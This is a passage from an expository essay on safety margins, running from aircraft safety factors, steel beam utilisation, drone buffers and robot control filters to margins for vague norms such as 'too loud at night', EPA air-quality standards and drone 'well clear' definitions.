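| Safety factor | Structural weight saved | Probability of a load that breaks the airframe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 3.4 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 88 in a million |

Lowering the safety factor from 1.4 to 1.25 saves about one and a half times as much weight as lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4, but adds nearly eight times as much risk. Engineers writing NASA's 1996 standard similarly judged that going below 1.4 would not save much weight for the extra risk.

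Zipay and colleagues think there are better ways to save weight. A manufacturer can tighten its tolerances or select stronger batches of metal, and operators can sometimes prevent the worst loads. They particularly object to arbitrary "uncertainty factors", which engineers add early in a design. The weight these factors add is almost impossible to remove later. The Apollo programme budgeted $10,000 for every pound it took out, and the Shuttle programme $50,000.

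### Steel that carries little load

*Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (Moynihan and Allwood, 2014) examined 10,130 beams from the designs of 23 British buildings and calculated each beam's *utilisation ratio*, the demand on the beam divided by the most that the design code allows. A beam with a ratio of 1 has no strength beyond what the code requires, but that requirement already includes safety factors.

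The mean ratio was 0.40 when every beam counted equally and 0.54 when heavier beams counted for more. Twice as many beams had ratios below 0.2 as above 0.8.

Safety factors can't explain these figures, because the ratio already includes them. British safety factors for steel had also fallen, from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 under the Eurocode, according to a history that Moynihan and Allwood cite. Moynihan and Allwood mainly blame *rationalisation*, the practice of using a few section sizes repeatedly. An engineer sizes the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and copies it to places where a lighter one would do. This wastes steel but saves labour, since the builders have fewer kinds of beam to order and connect, and are less likely to mix them up on site. Fabrication labour cost about as much as the material in 1960 and nearly three times as much by 1990.

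Standard beam sizes are close enough together to let designers match capacity to load fairly well. A typical beam has 85% of the capacity of the next size up, so a mean ratio of demand to capacity of about 0.9 should be possible. One small set of 35 beams reached that ratio, and its designer said there had been time to work thoroughly and no late changes.

Moynihan and Allwood estimate that better-fitting beams would have saved 36% of the steel, assuming weight falls in proportion to strength. But a deeper beam can be twice as strong without being twice as heavy, so the real saving would probably be smaller. The study also left out floor vibration, which governed the design in large parts of three buildings, although those three used their steel better than average.

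In a later study, *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (2018), Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues, including Allwood, propose a different main cause. They found that 36% of the steel mass was unused, but that mean utilisation did not correlate with either the regularity of the structure or its cost. If rationalisation were the main cause, we would expect utilisation to correlate at least with regularity. They attribute most of the unused steel to designers' apparent reluctance to take any beam above 0.8 of its capacity. Both habits may contribute, since an engineer can size the critical beam to 0.8 and then use the same size elsewhere, but the later result makes labour costs less convincing as the only explanation.

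A designer who stops at a utilisation of 0.8 multiplies the code's safety factor by 1.25. The steel beam in the earlier Eurocode example needed a characteristic strength of 141, and this designer would give it 176. The code committee can't rely on the difference, because another designer may go to 0.95. Dunant and colleagues found that designs made with the help of software had markedly better utilisation, so this extra margin may shrink as more designers use such software.

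### Airspace

The drone flying at 10 metres per second needed a buffer of 24 metres. In a field 400 metres square, that leaves a square 352 metres on each side, or 77% of the area. The share lost is much larger in small or narrow fields, because they have more edge relative to their area.

| Field | Speed | Buffer | Usable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 m | 10 m/s | 24 m | 91% |
| 400 × 400 m | 10 m/s | 24 m | 77% |
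| 400 × 400 m | 5 m/s | 11.5 m | 89% |
| 100 × 1,600 m | 10 m/s | 24 m | 50% |

Halving the speed recovers about half of the lost area but doubles the flying time. An operator can avoid most of that delay by slowing down only near the edges, if the geofence recalculates its buffer during the flight as Safeguard does.

A buffer can greatly increase the area of a keep-out zone. Adding a 24-metre buffer to a circle of radius 10 metres around a mast increases the radius to 34 metres and makes the area more than eleven times as large.

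### Time and failed tasks

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) measured the cost of margins for a simulated wheeled robot in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. They sent the robot through a maze 200 times with each of several barrier-function filters, while random disturbances displaced it.

| Filter | Mean mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
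|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Filter without a margin | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Adjustable margin, on average about half the full size | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Full margin | 54.4 s | 0% |

(Breaking the condition means approaching an obstacle too fast, which need not end in a collision.)

The filter's time is 12% longer with the full margin than with no margin. The adjustable margin adds 2.6 seconds and removes most of the violations. The full margin adds another 3.1 seconds and removes the rest.

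The adjustable margin starts at full size, which the designers know to be sufficient, and shrinks as evidence accumulates. For each smaller candidate, the robot keeps a score that starts at 1. In the worked example, the robot multiplies the score by 1.05 after a good step, in which the error stays within the allowance, and by 0.55 after a bad one, in which it doesn't. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 good steps. If the true chance of a bad step is always 10% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the robot checks.

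A pass only shows that the risk was low at some time in the past, so the method also needs a limit on how fast conditions can change. The average margin stayed at 97% of full size with crude limits on that change and fell to 52% with detailed ones. The experiment also allowed up to a 30% chance of exceeding the margin at each step, which would be far too lax for a machine working near people.

A margin can also stop a robot from finishing its task. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, simulated a seven-joint robot arm reaching past an obstacle. They varied the share of the barrier value that the arm was allowed to lose in one planning step, and ran 500 scenarios at each setting.

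| Share it may give up | Reached the target | Avoided a collision | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.20 | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

At the strictest setting, the arm barely moved. Relaxing the setting to 0.05 raised the share of scenarios in which the arm reached its target by 30 percentage points, and the share in which it collided by about one point. Even at the strictest setting, the arm collided in roughly one scenario in eight, because a neural network only approximated its barrier function.

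A badly chosen margin can be worse than none. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares three controllers for search-and-rescue robots over 500 matched runs. Without a margin, the robots completed 97.2% of missions, but only 50.2% without a collision. A fixed margin reduced collision-free completions to 34.4%, while one that adapted to conditions raised them to 81.2%. Both margins prevented collisions with terrain and victims, but robots with the fixed margin ran into fire more often than robots with no margin.

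Two margins of the same size can also have different costs. In *DR2-MPPI* (2026), two planners kept the same effective clearance of 1.88 metres from traffic, and each completed 100 runs without a collision. One had an average cost score of 7.29 and the other 9.95, where lower is better. (A planner that collides in 3% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of a clean hundred, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally safe.)

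Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, used the two-part margin term of Nanayakkara and colleagues on a real tracked robot, but let its settings change as the robot moved. Their controller samples positions around the robot's estimated position, calculates how much its commands would differ between them, and chooses the settings that best limit a possible violation. In the trials, it performed better overall than the existing versions.

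Adaptive methods still need an assumed upper bound on the system's unknown parameters. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) recommends setting this bound generously, because an underestimate invalidates the safety proof, while an overestimate makes the controller more cautious at first.

### The best size

If both costs can be put in the same units, the best margin follows from a short calculation. Let m be the margin in metres, c the cost of each metre and L the loss from a breach. The boundary may be closer than estimated by an uncertain distance X, and a breach occurs when X is greater than m. The expected total cost is

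C(m) = c·m + L·P(X > m)

Widening the margin by a tiny amount costs c per metre and reduces the expected loss by L·f(m) per metre, where f is the probability density of X. The margin is worth widening as long as the second figure is larger, so the best margin is where

c = L·f(m)

and the density is falling. For a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this gives

m = σ·√(2 ln(L / (c·σ·√(2π))))

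With σ = 2 metres and c = 1, the best margin is 6.5 metres if a breach costs 1,000. Widening it from 5.5 to 6.5 metres costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 2.4. The next metre also costs 1 but reduces the loss by only 0.5. If a breach costs 10,000, the best margin is 7.8 metres, so a tenfold increase in the loss adds only 1.3 metres. (If a breach costs less than about 5, no margin is worth having.)

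That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavier tail. Scaled to the same standard deviation of 2 metres, it has the density

f(m) = (1/π)·(1 + m²/4)⁻²

Both distributions put about 95% of errors within 4 metres of zero, but they lead to very different margins.

| Error distribution | Loss from a breach | Best margin | Chance of a breach | Expected total cost |
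|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 6.5 m | 1 in 1,800 | 7.1 |
| Normal | 10,000 | 7.8 m | 1 in 21,000 | 8.3 |
| Heavier tail | 1,000 | 8.2 m | 1 in 350 | 11.1 |
| Heavier tail | 10,000 | 14.9 m | 1 in 2,000 | 19.9 |

Wrongly assuming a normal error is more expensive than wrongly assuming a heavy tail. Suppose a breach costs 10,000. A designer who assumes a normal error chooses a margin of 7.8 metres. If the tail is in fact heavy, the chance of a breach is 1 in 300 and the expected total cost is 41, instead of 20 with the right margin. A designer who wrongly assumes a heavy tail pays about 15 instead of 8. When the shape of the tail can't be determined from the data, this difference is a good reason to choose a margin nearer the one for a heavy tail.

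People may not agree on a value for L when the loss is a human life, but the formula can still expose inconsistencies. With a normal error of 2 metres, someone who insists on a 10-metre margin treats a breach as about 1.3 million times as bad as losing a metre. If the same person accepts 6.5 metres elsewhere, where the danger is similar and losing a metre matters about as much, at least one of the margins is probably wrong.

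### Adding allowances together

A buffer often has several parts. Four allowances of 3 metres add up to 12 metres, but independent errors rarely all reach their full size in the same direction at once. Engineers can therefore combine them as a *root sum of squares*:

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 metres

Independent errors can share a margin smaller than the sum of their separate allowances because their variances add up. Suppose there are four such errors, each normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so that each exceeds its 3-metre allowance about once in 740 times. The total error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so it exceeds 6 metres equally rarely. It would exceed 12 metres, the sum of the four allowances, about once in a billion times, which is far more protection than each separate allowance provides.

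Errors with a common cause need a larger margin. Wind, for example, can push a drone off its path and lengthen its stopping distance at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same protection takes 9.5 metres, and if all four are perfectly correlated, it takes the full 12.

The root sum of squares also fails when each allowance is a hard limit rather than a multiple of the standard deviation. If four independent errors are each equally likely to lie anywhere within 3 metres either way, their total exceeds the root sum of squares, 6 metres, in the dangerous direction one time in 24. A designer who needs a guarantee against every combination has to use the plain sum, which is why the robot's filter added its three terms to reach 0.35 metres.

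Only the errors in a buffer can be combined as a root sum of squares. In the drone's 24-metre buffer, these are the 3 metres for position and the 1 metre for the map, which combine to 3.2 metres instead of 4. The other 20 metres are reaction and braking distance, which the drone will travel on every approach, so they have to be added in full. This reduces the buffer to 23.2 metres.

Safety factors multiply, which makes an unnoticed one more expensive. The hidden margin in the German snow maps raised a factor of 1.5 to about 2.1. If the designer also uses only 80% of the beam's capacity, the factor on the snow load rises to 2.6. Each person involved may have added a reasonable margin without knowing what the others had added.

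### When users take the margin back

People sometimes respond to a larger margin by using it up, as the drivers with better brakes did in Hansson's example.

The figures from the three-second rule show how easily this can happen. The driver at 30 metres per second needed about 94 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. Brakes that slow the car at 9 metres per second squared reduce this to 80 metres, so a driver who keeps to the same speed gains 14 metres of margin. But a driver who speeds up to 33 metres per second needs 94 metres again, and any collision at full speed would involve 21% more energy.

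Drivers may react in this way without cancelling the whole benefit. A strong version of the idea holds that people adjust their behaviour until the risk is back where it was. Deaths per mile driven fell over decades in countries such as the United States as cars gained better brakes, seat belts and airbags, which counts against that version. The fall doesn't rule out partial compensation, because roads, medical care and drink-driving laws improved too. A fair test would compare crashes, not just speeds or braking points, between similar drivers with and without the better brakes.

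Some engineers have used up a margin by treating a calculated safety factor of 2.0 as a reason to skip structural tests. Other people can use up a margin even when its owner doesn't, as when drivers move into the long gap that a cautious truck driver leaves ahead.

The steel designers did the opposite, adding a margin of their own to the one they already had. The difference probably comes from what people notice and what they gain. A driver feels better brakes at every stop and uses them to arrive sooner. Nobody in a building feels the spare strength of a roof beam, and Moynihan and Allwood point out that a fabricator paid by the tonne has no reason to use less steel.

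An authority that expects people to use up half of any margin could ask for 13 metres to get 6.5. But those who obey would then have to keep twice the distance they need, and anyone who learned that the figure was padded would have a better excuse for ignoring it. Enforcing the limit, where possible, removes the need for padding. A drone pilot can gradually shrink a self-imposed 100-metre margin, but Safeguard will cut the power at the terminate boundary however confident the pilot has become.

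## Boundaries that are unknown and boundaries that are vague

Safeguard can cut a drone's power at a set distance from the fence because somebody has entered the fence's coordinates. A city rule against music that is "too loud at night" sets no exact limit, so a bar owner who wants to obey it with a margin first has to decide what volume to measure the margin from.

The builder did not know what load would break the beam, but could find out by piling on weight until it broke. The bar owner does not know what sound level is too loud, and no test can settle that question. Even if the owner knew the exact sound level at every window in the street, how many people woke up and how long each of them lay awake, sensible neighbours would still disagree at some levels about whether the music was too loud, and neither side would be missing a fact.

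The beam's boundary is unknown, while the boundary of "too loud at night" is vague. A norm can have both problems, since the bar owner may also have a poor sound meter.

### Borderline cases

Philosophers broadly agree that a term is vague if it has *borderline cases*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. For example, music at night is not too loud at 30 decibels, about the level of a whisper, but it is at 90 decibels, about the level of a lawnmower. Some levels in between are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly too loud, and more information would not settle which they are.

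Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, presents it as three claims: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing a single grain never changes whether something is a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. Each claim seems true, but anyone who accepts the first two can take away one grain at a time and conclude that the one grain left is a heap.

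The bar owner can make the same argument in the other direction. Music at 30 decibels is acceptable, and raising acceptable music by a tenth of a decibel, a change nobody can hear, never makes it too loud. After 600 such steps the music has reached 90 decibels and, by this reasoning, is still acceptable.

If weight is added to a beam one gram at a time, one particular gram eventually breaks it, and a test would show which. This answers the sorites argument that one more gram can never break a beam. The same kind of argument about loud music is harder to answer, because nobody can find the tenth of a decibel that makes the music too loud.

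Vagueness is closer to engineering than this contrast suggests. If a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram does no observable harm to rats, a toxicologist may divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. The result, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, is exact, but it is meant to identify a dose "unlikely to put humans at appreciable risk", in a definition that Clausen and Cantwell quote. They see serious vagueness there, and ask whether a probability of 0.5 counts as unlikely, or one in a thousand, or only one in a million. Similarly, the load that breaks a beam is a matter of fact, but no test would show that the Eurocodes' target failure probability of 7 in 100,000 is low enough. Engineers have therefore long kept numerical margins for vague goals, after somebody chose a number to stand for the goal.

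### The argument for transfer

That history suggests an argument that margins also work for vague norms. It has four premises.

1. The norm has a boundary, or at least a borderline zone whose outer edge someone can fix.
2. People can measure their distance from that boundary or edge.
3. Moving further away never makes things worse.
4. People can estimate the size of the uncertainty.

Therefore, a large enough margin keeps behaviour acceptable.

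The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. People need the fourth to work out how large the margin has to be and the second to check that they are keeping it. If the third is true, an oversized margin reduces performance but not safety. All four are plausible for a beam under a known load, but each could fail for a vague norm. There may be no scale to measure on, moving away from one kind of wrong may lead towards another, and there may be no records for estimating the uncertainty. The first premise comes before the others because a margin has to be a distance from something.

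Whether it is true depends partly on what vagueness is. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular accounts, and each has different consequences for keeping a margin.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think the boundary is sharp. *Vagueness*, a chapter for a Routledge companion to the philosophy of language, describes epistemicism as the idea that vagueness is mainly our ignorance of where such boundaries lie. The line might be at exactly 60 decibels, so that music at 60.1 is too loud, though nobody could discover this. One of the 600 steps in the bar owner's argument is then false.

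Many people find this hard to believe, because it is unclear what could have put the line at 60 rather than 60.3. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, answers that a word's meaning depends on how all its speakers use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had talked about noise slightly differently, the line would have been in a slightly different place.

Williamson explains our ignorance with a *margin-for-error principle*. To know something, a person must not merely be right but be right in all sufficiently similar cases too. Someone who glances at a stadium and thinks that it holds more than 20,000 people does not know this if it holds 20,001, because the same glance would have produced the same belief about a crowd of 19,999. If it holds 40,000, the person may well know. With vague words, what could easily have been different is the line itself. For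 some margin m, the principle implies:

If someone knows that music at x decibels is acceptable, music at x + m decibels is also acceptable.

Suppose the line is at 60 decibels and m is 4. The owner can know that the music is acceptable if it is no louder than 56 decibels. Between 56 and 60, the music is still acceptable, but the owner can't know that it is.

This margin marks off true beliefs that are too lucky to count as knowledge, so despite its name it is not a safety margin, and an owner who plays music at 58 decibels does nothing wrong. Its width depends on how well people can judge and how easily usage could have shifted. A safety margin should be wider when a breach could kill someone than when it would only draw a complaint, but the margin for error may be the same in both cases. Unlike an engineer's buffer, it also needs another 4 decibels for each further layer of knowledge. Owners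 must stay at or below 52 decibels to know that they know, and at or below 48 for one more layer.

Adding a norm such as "do only what you know to be acceptable" would turn the principle into a safety rule. The owner still couldn't work out that the rule means stopping at 56, because that would require knowing that the line is at 60. In practice, the owner would have to keep to levels that are clearly acceptable.

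Epistemicism nevertheless supports the first premise best, because it holds that the norm has a real boundary, as the beam does. The owner could even assign probabilities to the line's position, as an engineer does to an unknown strength. If the line seems equally likely to be at 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70 decibels, music at 52 has a one in five chance of being too loud, and the owner can weigh that against the drawbacks of quieter music. But nobody can check the owner's probabilities the way an engineer can check probabilities about strength by breaking some beams.

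### Five ways to draw the line

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine rejects the idea that a vague word has a hidden sharp boundary. He argues that if a vague sentence is already true or false, making it more precise should not change that. But people could make "music at 58 decibels is too loud" precise in a way that makes it true or in a way that makes it false, so it is neither true nor false until they do.

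This leads to *supervaluationism*. An *admissible sharpening* is one acceptable way of drawing a precise line for a vague term. It has to put clear cases on the right side and respect obvious connections, so that if music at 55 decibels is too loud, the same music at 60 is too. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. The sorites argument fails because on each sharpening one step makes the music too loud, though which step it is varies between sharpenings.

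Suppose there are five acceptable ways to make "too loud at night" precise, with limits of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 decibels at the nearest bedroom window.

| Sound level | Sharpenings on which it is too loud | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48 dB | none | acceptable |
| 58 dB | those at 50 and 55 | borderline |
| 72 dB | all five | too loud |

A cautious owner can limit the music to volumes that every admissible sharpening permits, which means at most 50 decibels. If the owner's meter can read up to 3 decibels too low, the reading must stay at or below 47. This is enough to satisfy the first premise, because the zone between 50 and 70 has an outer edge from which the owner can keep a margin, even though nobody has found a single boundary.

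A better meter reduces only the 3-decibel measurement error. With an error of 1 decibel, the owner can go up to a reading of 49, and with a perfect meter, up to 50. The 20 decibels between the strictest and the most lenient sharpening remain until someone decides on a limit. If the city council sets a legal limit of 55 decibels, the owner with the original meter can turn the music up to a reading of 52 without breaking the law. Neighbours may still reasonably disagree about whether music at 54 is too loud, but their disagreement no longer affects whether it is legal.

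The owner also can't reduce the total by combining the two parts as a root sum of squares, because the gap between the sharpenings is not an error that could cancel an error in the meter.

Supervaluationism is a theory of truth, and the decision to stay at 50 decibels doesn't follow from it alone. That further choice suits someone planning what to do. A court deciding whether to fine the owner might reasonably do so only if the music was too loud on every sharpening, which means above 70 decibels. Between 50 and 70, the owner would be risking the neighbours' sleep but would not be clearly guilty.

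Acting only where everyone's line permits it also means that the strictest sharpening alone sets the limit. Any doubt about which sharpenings are admissible is therefore doubt about the limit itself. Accepting one at 40 decibels, for example, would lower the owner's limit by 10.

### Choosing a degree

Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. Nicholas Smith argues that an adequate account of vagueness must allow for sentences that are truer than false ones but less true than true ones. "The music is too loud" might be true to degree 0 at 50 decibels, 0.4 at 58 and 1 at 70. This fits the feeling that nothing changes suddenly as the volume rises, but it gives the owner no sharp line, so somebody has to set the limit by choosing the highest degree of truth that is still tolerable.

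If the degree rises evenly from 0 at 50 decibels to 1 at 70, the choice has these effects:

| Highest degree tolerated | Limit | Highest reading with a 3 dB error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 dB | 47 dB |
| 0.1 | 52 dB | 49 dB |
| 0.25 | 55 dB | 52 dB |
| 0.5 | 60 dB | 57 dB |

The strictest choice gives the same limit as requiring the volume to be permissible under all five sharpenings. The other choices let the owner be a little louder in exchange for being slightly in the wrong, which seems reasonable when the worst result is an annoyed neighbour. The theory gives no reason to prefer any row of the table.

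A degree of truth differs from a probability. If music has a 10% chance of exceeding a legal limit, a better measurement will show whether it does, but music that is too loud to degree 0.1 stays at 0.1 however well it is measured. Some researchers have still used probability for vagueness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces one such proposal to the mathematician Émile Borel, who replaced the sudden step from "no" to "yes" with a smooth curve. A survey could supply such a curve by recording what share of residents call each sound level too loud. The owner would then have real data, but the council would still have to decide whether 5% or 20% of residents is too many.

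All three accounts therefore allow the owner to stop at 50 decibels, and they differ mainly on what is happening above that level. This helps the first premise somewhat, since people can keep a margin without first settling the philosophy of vagueness. However, the edge at 50 comes from a judgement about which cases are clear. When a norm affects millions of people, somebody has to make that judgement officially and defend it against people who would have judged differently.

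### An adequate margin of safety

American air pollution law has required a margin of safety in air quality standards since 1970, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Thompson, writing in a law journal, calls this a novel application of an engineering concept to public health. Under section 109(b)(1), the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" while allowing "an adequate margin of safety".

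The EPA sets a standard for a pollutant much as an engineer would size a beam. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the agency identifies the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowers it to provide an adequate margin, and sets the standard there.

Some pollutants have no known concentration below which they are harmless. The Supreme Court called ozone and particulate matter "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero and so require "judgments of degree". Judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that passage in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling on fine particles, which are soot and other specks less than 2.5 micrometres across.

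Suppose scientists knew exactly how many early deaths each extra microgram of fine particles causes. They could calculate that one limit would mean 3,000 deaths a year and another 5,000, but they still couldn't determine by measurement which limit is compatible with "protecting public health", because the phrase is vague.

Earlier in the *Whitman* case, the D.C. Circuit (1999) had objected to this. The appeals judges accepted that the EPA was considering reasonable factors, but found that it had no definite criterion for drawing lines and had failed to explain "how much is too much". They concluded that the EPA's reading of the Act gave the agency lawmaking power that the Constitution reserves for Congress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that conclusion. It read "requisite" as sufficient but not more than necessary, and considered that enough guidance. The D.C. Circuit (2002) then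 rejected the remaining challenges to the fine-particle standards.

The Supreme Court was right that officials can work with such an instruction, but it did not say how much is too much. "Sufficient but not more than necessary" helps officials only if they already know what the standard has to be sufficient for. The Court also confirmed that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets a standard. That rules out the usual way of finding the best margin, which is to widen it until the next step costs more than it saves. If every reduction does some good and cost doesn't count, the calculation alone would set the limit at zero.

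But Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in the same case that the Act does not require eliminating all risk, and that the Administrator may disregard risks that are trivial in context. The law takes costs into account later, when states plan how to meet the standard and officials set deadlines.

In its latest rule on particulate matter, the EPA (2024) says the margin is meant to allow for inconclusive evidence and to protect people against hazards that research has not yet identified. Both purposes concern unknowns. The Administrator must also judge how much protection is "requisite", which is a vague matter, and how to provide the margin. The EPA considers how serious the health effects are, how many sensitive people there are, and how uncertain the evidence is. Congress was more precise about whom to protect. According to the Senate's report on the 1970 law, a standard should protect a representative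 sample of a sensitive group, such as people with asthma, but need not protect the group's most sensitive member.

That rule lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The limit was 15 in 1997 and fell to 12 in 2012, and a previous Administrator kept it there in 2020. Those who set the limits reached different figures from overlapping evidence.

| Who | Preferred limit (µg/m³) | Reason or recommendation |
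|---|---|---|
| Administrator in 2020 | 12 | Below 13.5, the average of the mean concentrations in key studies |
| Majority of scientific advisers in the new review | 8 to 10 | The old limit was not adequate |
| Minority of those advisers | 10 to 11 | The old limit was not adequate |
| Industry groups in court | 10 rather than 9 | The EPA's own evidence pointed more towards 10 |
| Administrator in 2024 | 9 | Just below 9.3, the lowest mean in the key US studies |

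Some of the change came from new evidence, including the study with a mean of 9.3, and one adviser who had supported a limit of 12 in the earlier review now found it inadequate. But the second Administrator also weighed the older studies differently, by looking at the lowest mean instead of the average. Better studies can narrow differences that come from the evidence, much as a better meter removes the bar owner's 3 decibels, but they may do little about differences in how Administrators weigh the same studies.

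If every level an adviser recommended counts as an admissible sharpening, acting only where every sharpening permits it would have meant a limit of 8. The Administrator instead chose the middle of the majority's range, which is closer to picking a tolerable degree.

The size of the margin is also hard to state. The gap between 9.3 and 9 is only 0.3, but the EPA had calculated that a limit as high as 10.7 to 11 would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Measured from that range, the margin is about 2. The Administrator chose 9 so that people living in the most polluted places would also breathe air below the study levels.

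In November 2025, under new leadership, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own rule, partly because the agency had ignored costs. The judges refused in June 2026. They added that the evidence permitted judgements other than 9, and that their task was to check whether the Administrator had reasonably explained choosing it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision.

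The Act's rule for hazardous pollutants calls for an "ample" margin instead, and vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, showed how easily the two steps can merge. In the 1970s the EPA found no safe threshold for it. According to a later court opinion on Justia, the agency decided that limiting emissions to the level achievable with the best available technology would satisfy the requirement. That limit was based on what factories could do, with no estimate of what people could tolerate. In 1987 the full D.C. Circuit held that the EPA first had to decide, without considering cost, what level was safe, though not necessarily free of risk. The agency could consider cost and technology only when adding the ample margin, so in effect it had to fix the edge of the borderline zone before measuring a margin from it.

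The air pollution cases support the first premise in its weaker form. An institution can fix an edge for a vague norm, and anyone with a monitor can then check which side of it the air is on. The cases give much less reason to think the edge is in the right place. The two Administrators disagreed by 3 micrograms, ten times the gap between 9.3 and 9. When officials disagree this much about the edge, who fixes it can matter more than the size of the margin.

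### Is the edge arbitrary?

A critic may object that the margin has the same problem. If a tenth of a decibel can't make music too loud, it can't determine whether someone has kept a margin either. The bar owner's limit of 47 decibels would then be as arbitrary as any line through the middle of the borderline zone, and it would replace a vague rule with a falsely precise one.

Clausen and Cantwell's comparison of the three-second rule with a 2.9999-second rule suggests a reply. A driver 2.9999 seconds behind the next car is practically as safe as one three seconds behind. Safety determines roughly where the limit should be, since two seconds would be too short, but the exact number is chosen for convenience. The bar owner can defend the limit of 47 decibels in the same way. A reading of 47.1 would almost certainly be fine, but ruling it out sacrifices only a tenth of a decibel for a number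 that the staff can remember.

A definite limit also protects the owner against raising the volume in steps too small to notice, as in the sorites paradox. Someone who only vaguely intends to keep the music down can turn it up by a decibel every weekend, never notice a difference, and go from 47 to 70 decibels in under six months. With a fixed limit of 47, the owner knows that the first extra decibel is a breach. Other fixed limits would also give this protection.

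The reply that a line has to go somewhere works as long as the possible limits are so close together that choosing the wrong one does little harm, as with 2.9999 and 3 seconds or 47 and 47.1 decibels. For fine particles, 9 and 10 micrograms are both convenient round numbers, but the choice between them affects people's health and determines which places have to clean up their air, so an Administrator needs a better reason for picking one.

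## Measuring distance from a vague norm

The second premise of the argument for transferring margins to vague norms is that people can measure their distance from the boundary, or from the edge that somebody has fixed for it. An Administrator undecided between limits of 9 and 10 micrograms has a unit of measurement and a monitor that shows how far the air is from either limit. The argument needs something similar for every norm.

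A numerical scale is useful only if a small change in behaviour makes only a small difference to how acceptable the behaviour is. A drone that moves one metre gets at most one metre closer to the fence, so a 24-metre buffer can't disappear in a single step. If one small step could carry the drone from the middle of the field to the far side of the fence, no buffer would protect it.

### Putting numbers on "well clear"

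Under US right-of-way rules, a pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear". The rule does not define "well clear" as a distance. A pilot can judge it by eye, but a drone's software needs a number to compare its measurements with.

RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, published such numbers in 2017. As Cone, Wu and Lee explain in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, a drone stops being well clear only when three conditions hold at once:

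- The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- If both keep their course and speed, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A modified estimate of the time to their closest approach is 35 seconds or less.

The estimate is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r·c)

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which they are closing, and D is 4,000 feet. Inside 4,000 feet, τ counts as zero. For two aircraft closing head-on at 300 knots, τ falls to 35 seconds when they are about 18,600 feet apart. For one overtaking the other at 20 knots, it does so at about 4,600 feet. A plain 35 seconds at 20 knots would be only 1,200 feet, which is why the formula includes D.

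The horizontal and time thresholds had to work with TCAS II, a system on many larger aircraft that orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. If a drone's own alert came after a TCAS order, its pilot might receive contradictory instructions, so the standard makes the zone large enough to cover most situations in which TCAS would react. A research panel had proposed a vertical threshold of 700 feet, but aircraft at low altitude may normally fly 500 feet apart vertically, so a threshold of 500 feet or more could set off alerts about traffic that was already properly separated.

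A Lincoln Laboratory talk, *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019), lists a required probability of a near mid-air collision among the bases of the panel's 2015 definition. Ott's master's thesis, *Well Clear* (2014), describes the laboratory's earlier simulations, in which researchers built a model from a year of US radar data, generated ten million pairs of flight paths and mapped the chance of a near collision around an aircraft. The zone of moderate risk extended much further ahead of the aircraft than behind it.

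Ott asked pilots what they meant by "well clear", which none of the other work did. He showed 17 airline pilots and 17 general aviation pilots 64 encounters each on a traffic display, all with an aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude. The pilots clicked when they felt the aircraft had reached the well clear boundary.

| Direction of the other aircraft | Average distance at the click | Average time to closest approach |
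|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 33,700 to 37,600 ft | 28 to 47 s |
| From behind | 13,800 to 17,200 ft | 144 to 152 s |

(The ranges cover the averages for different speeds, traffic levels and types of aircraft.)

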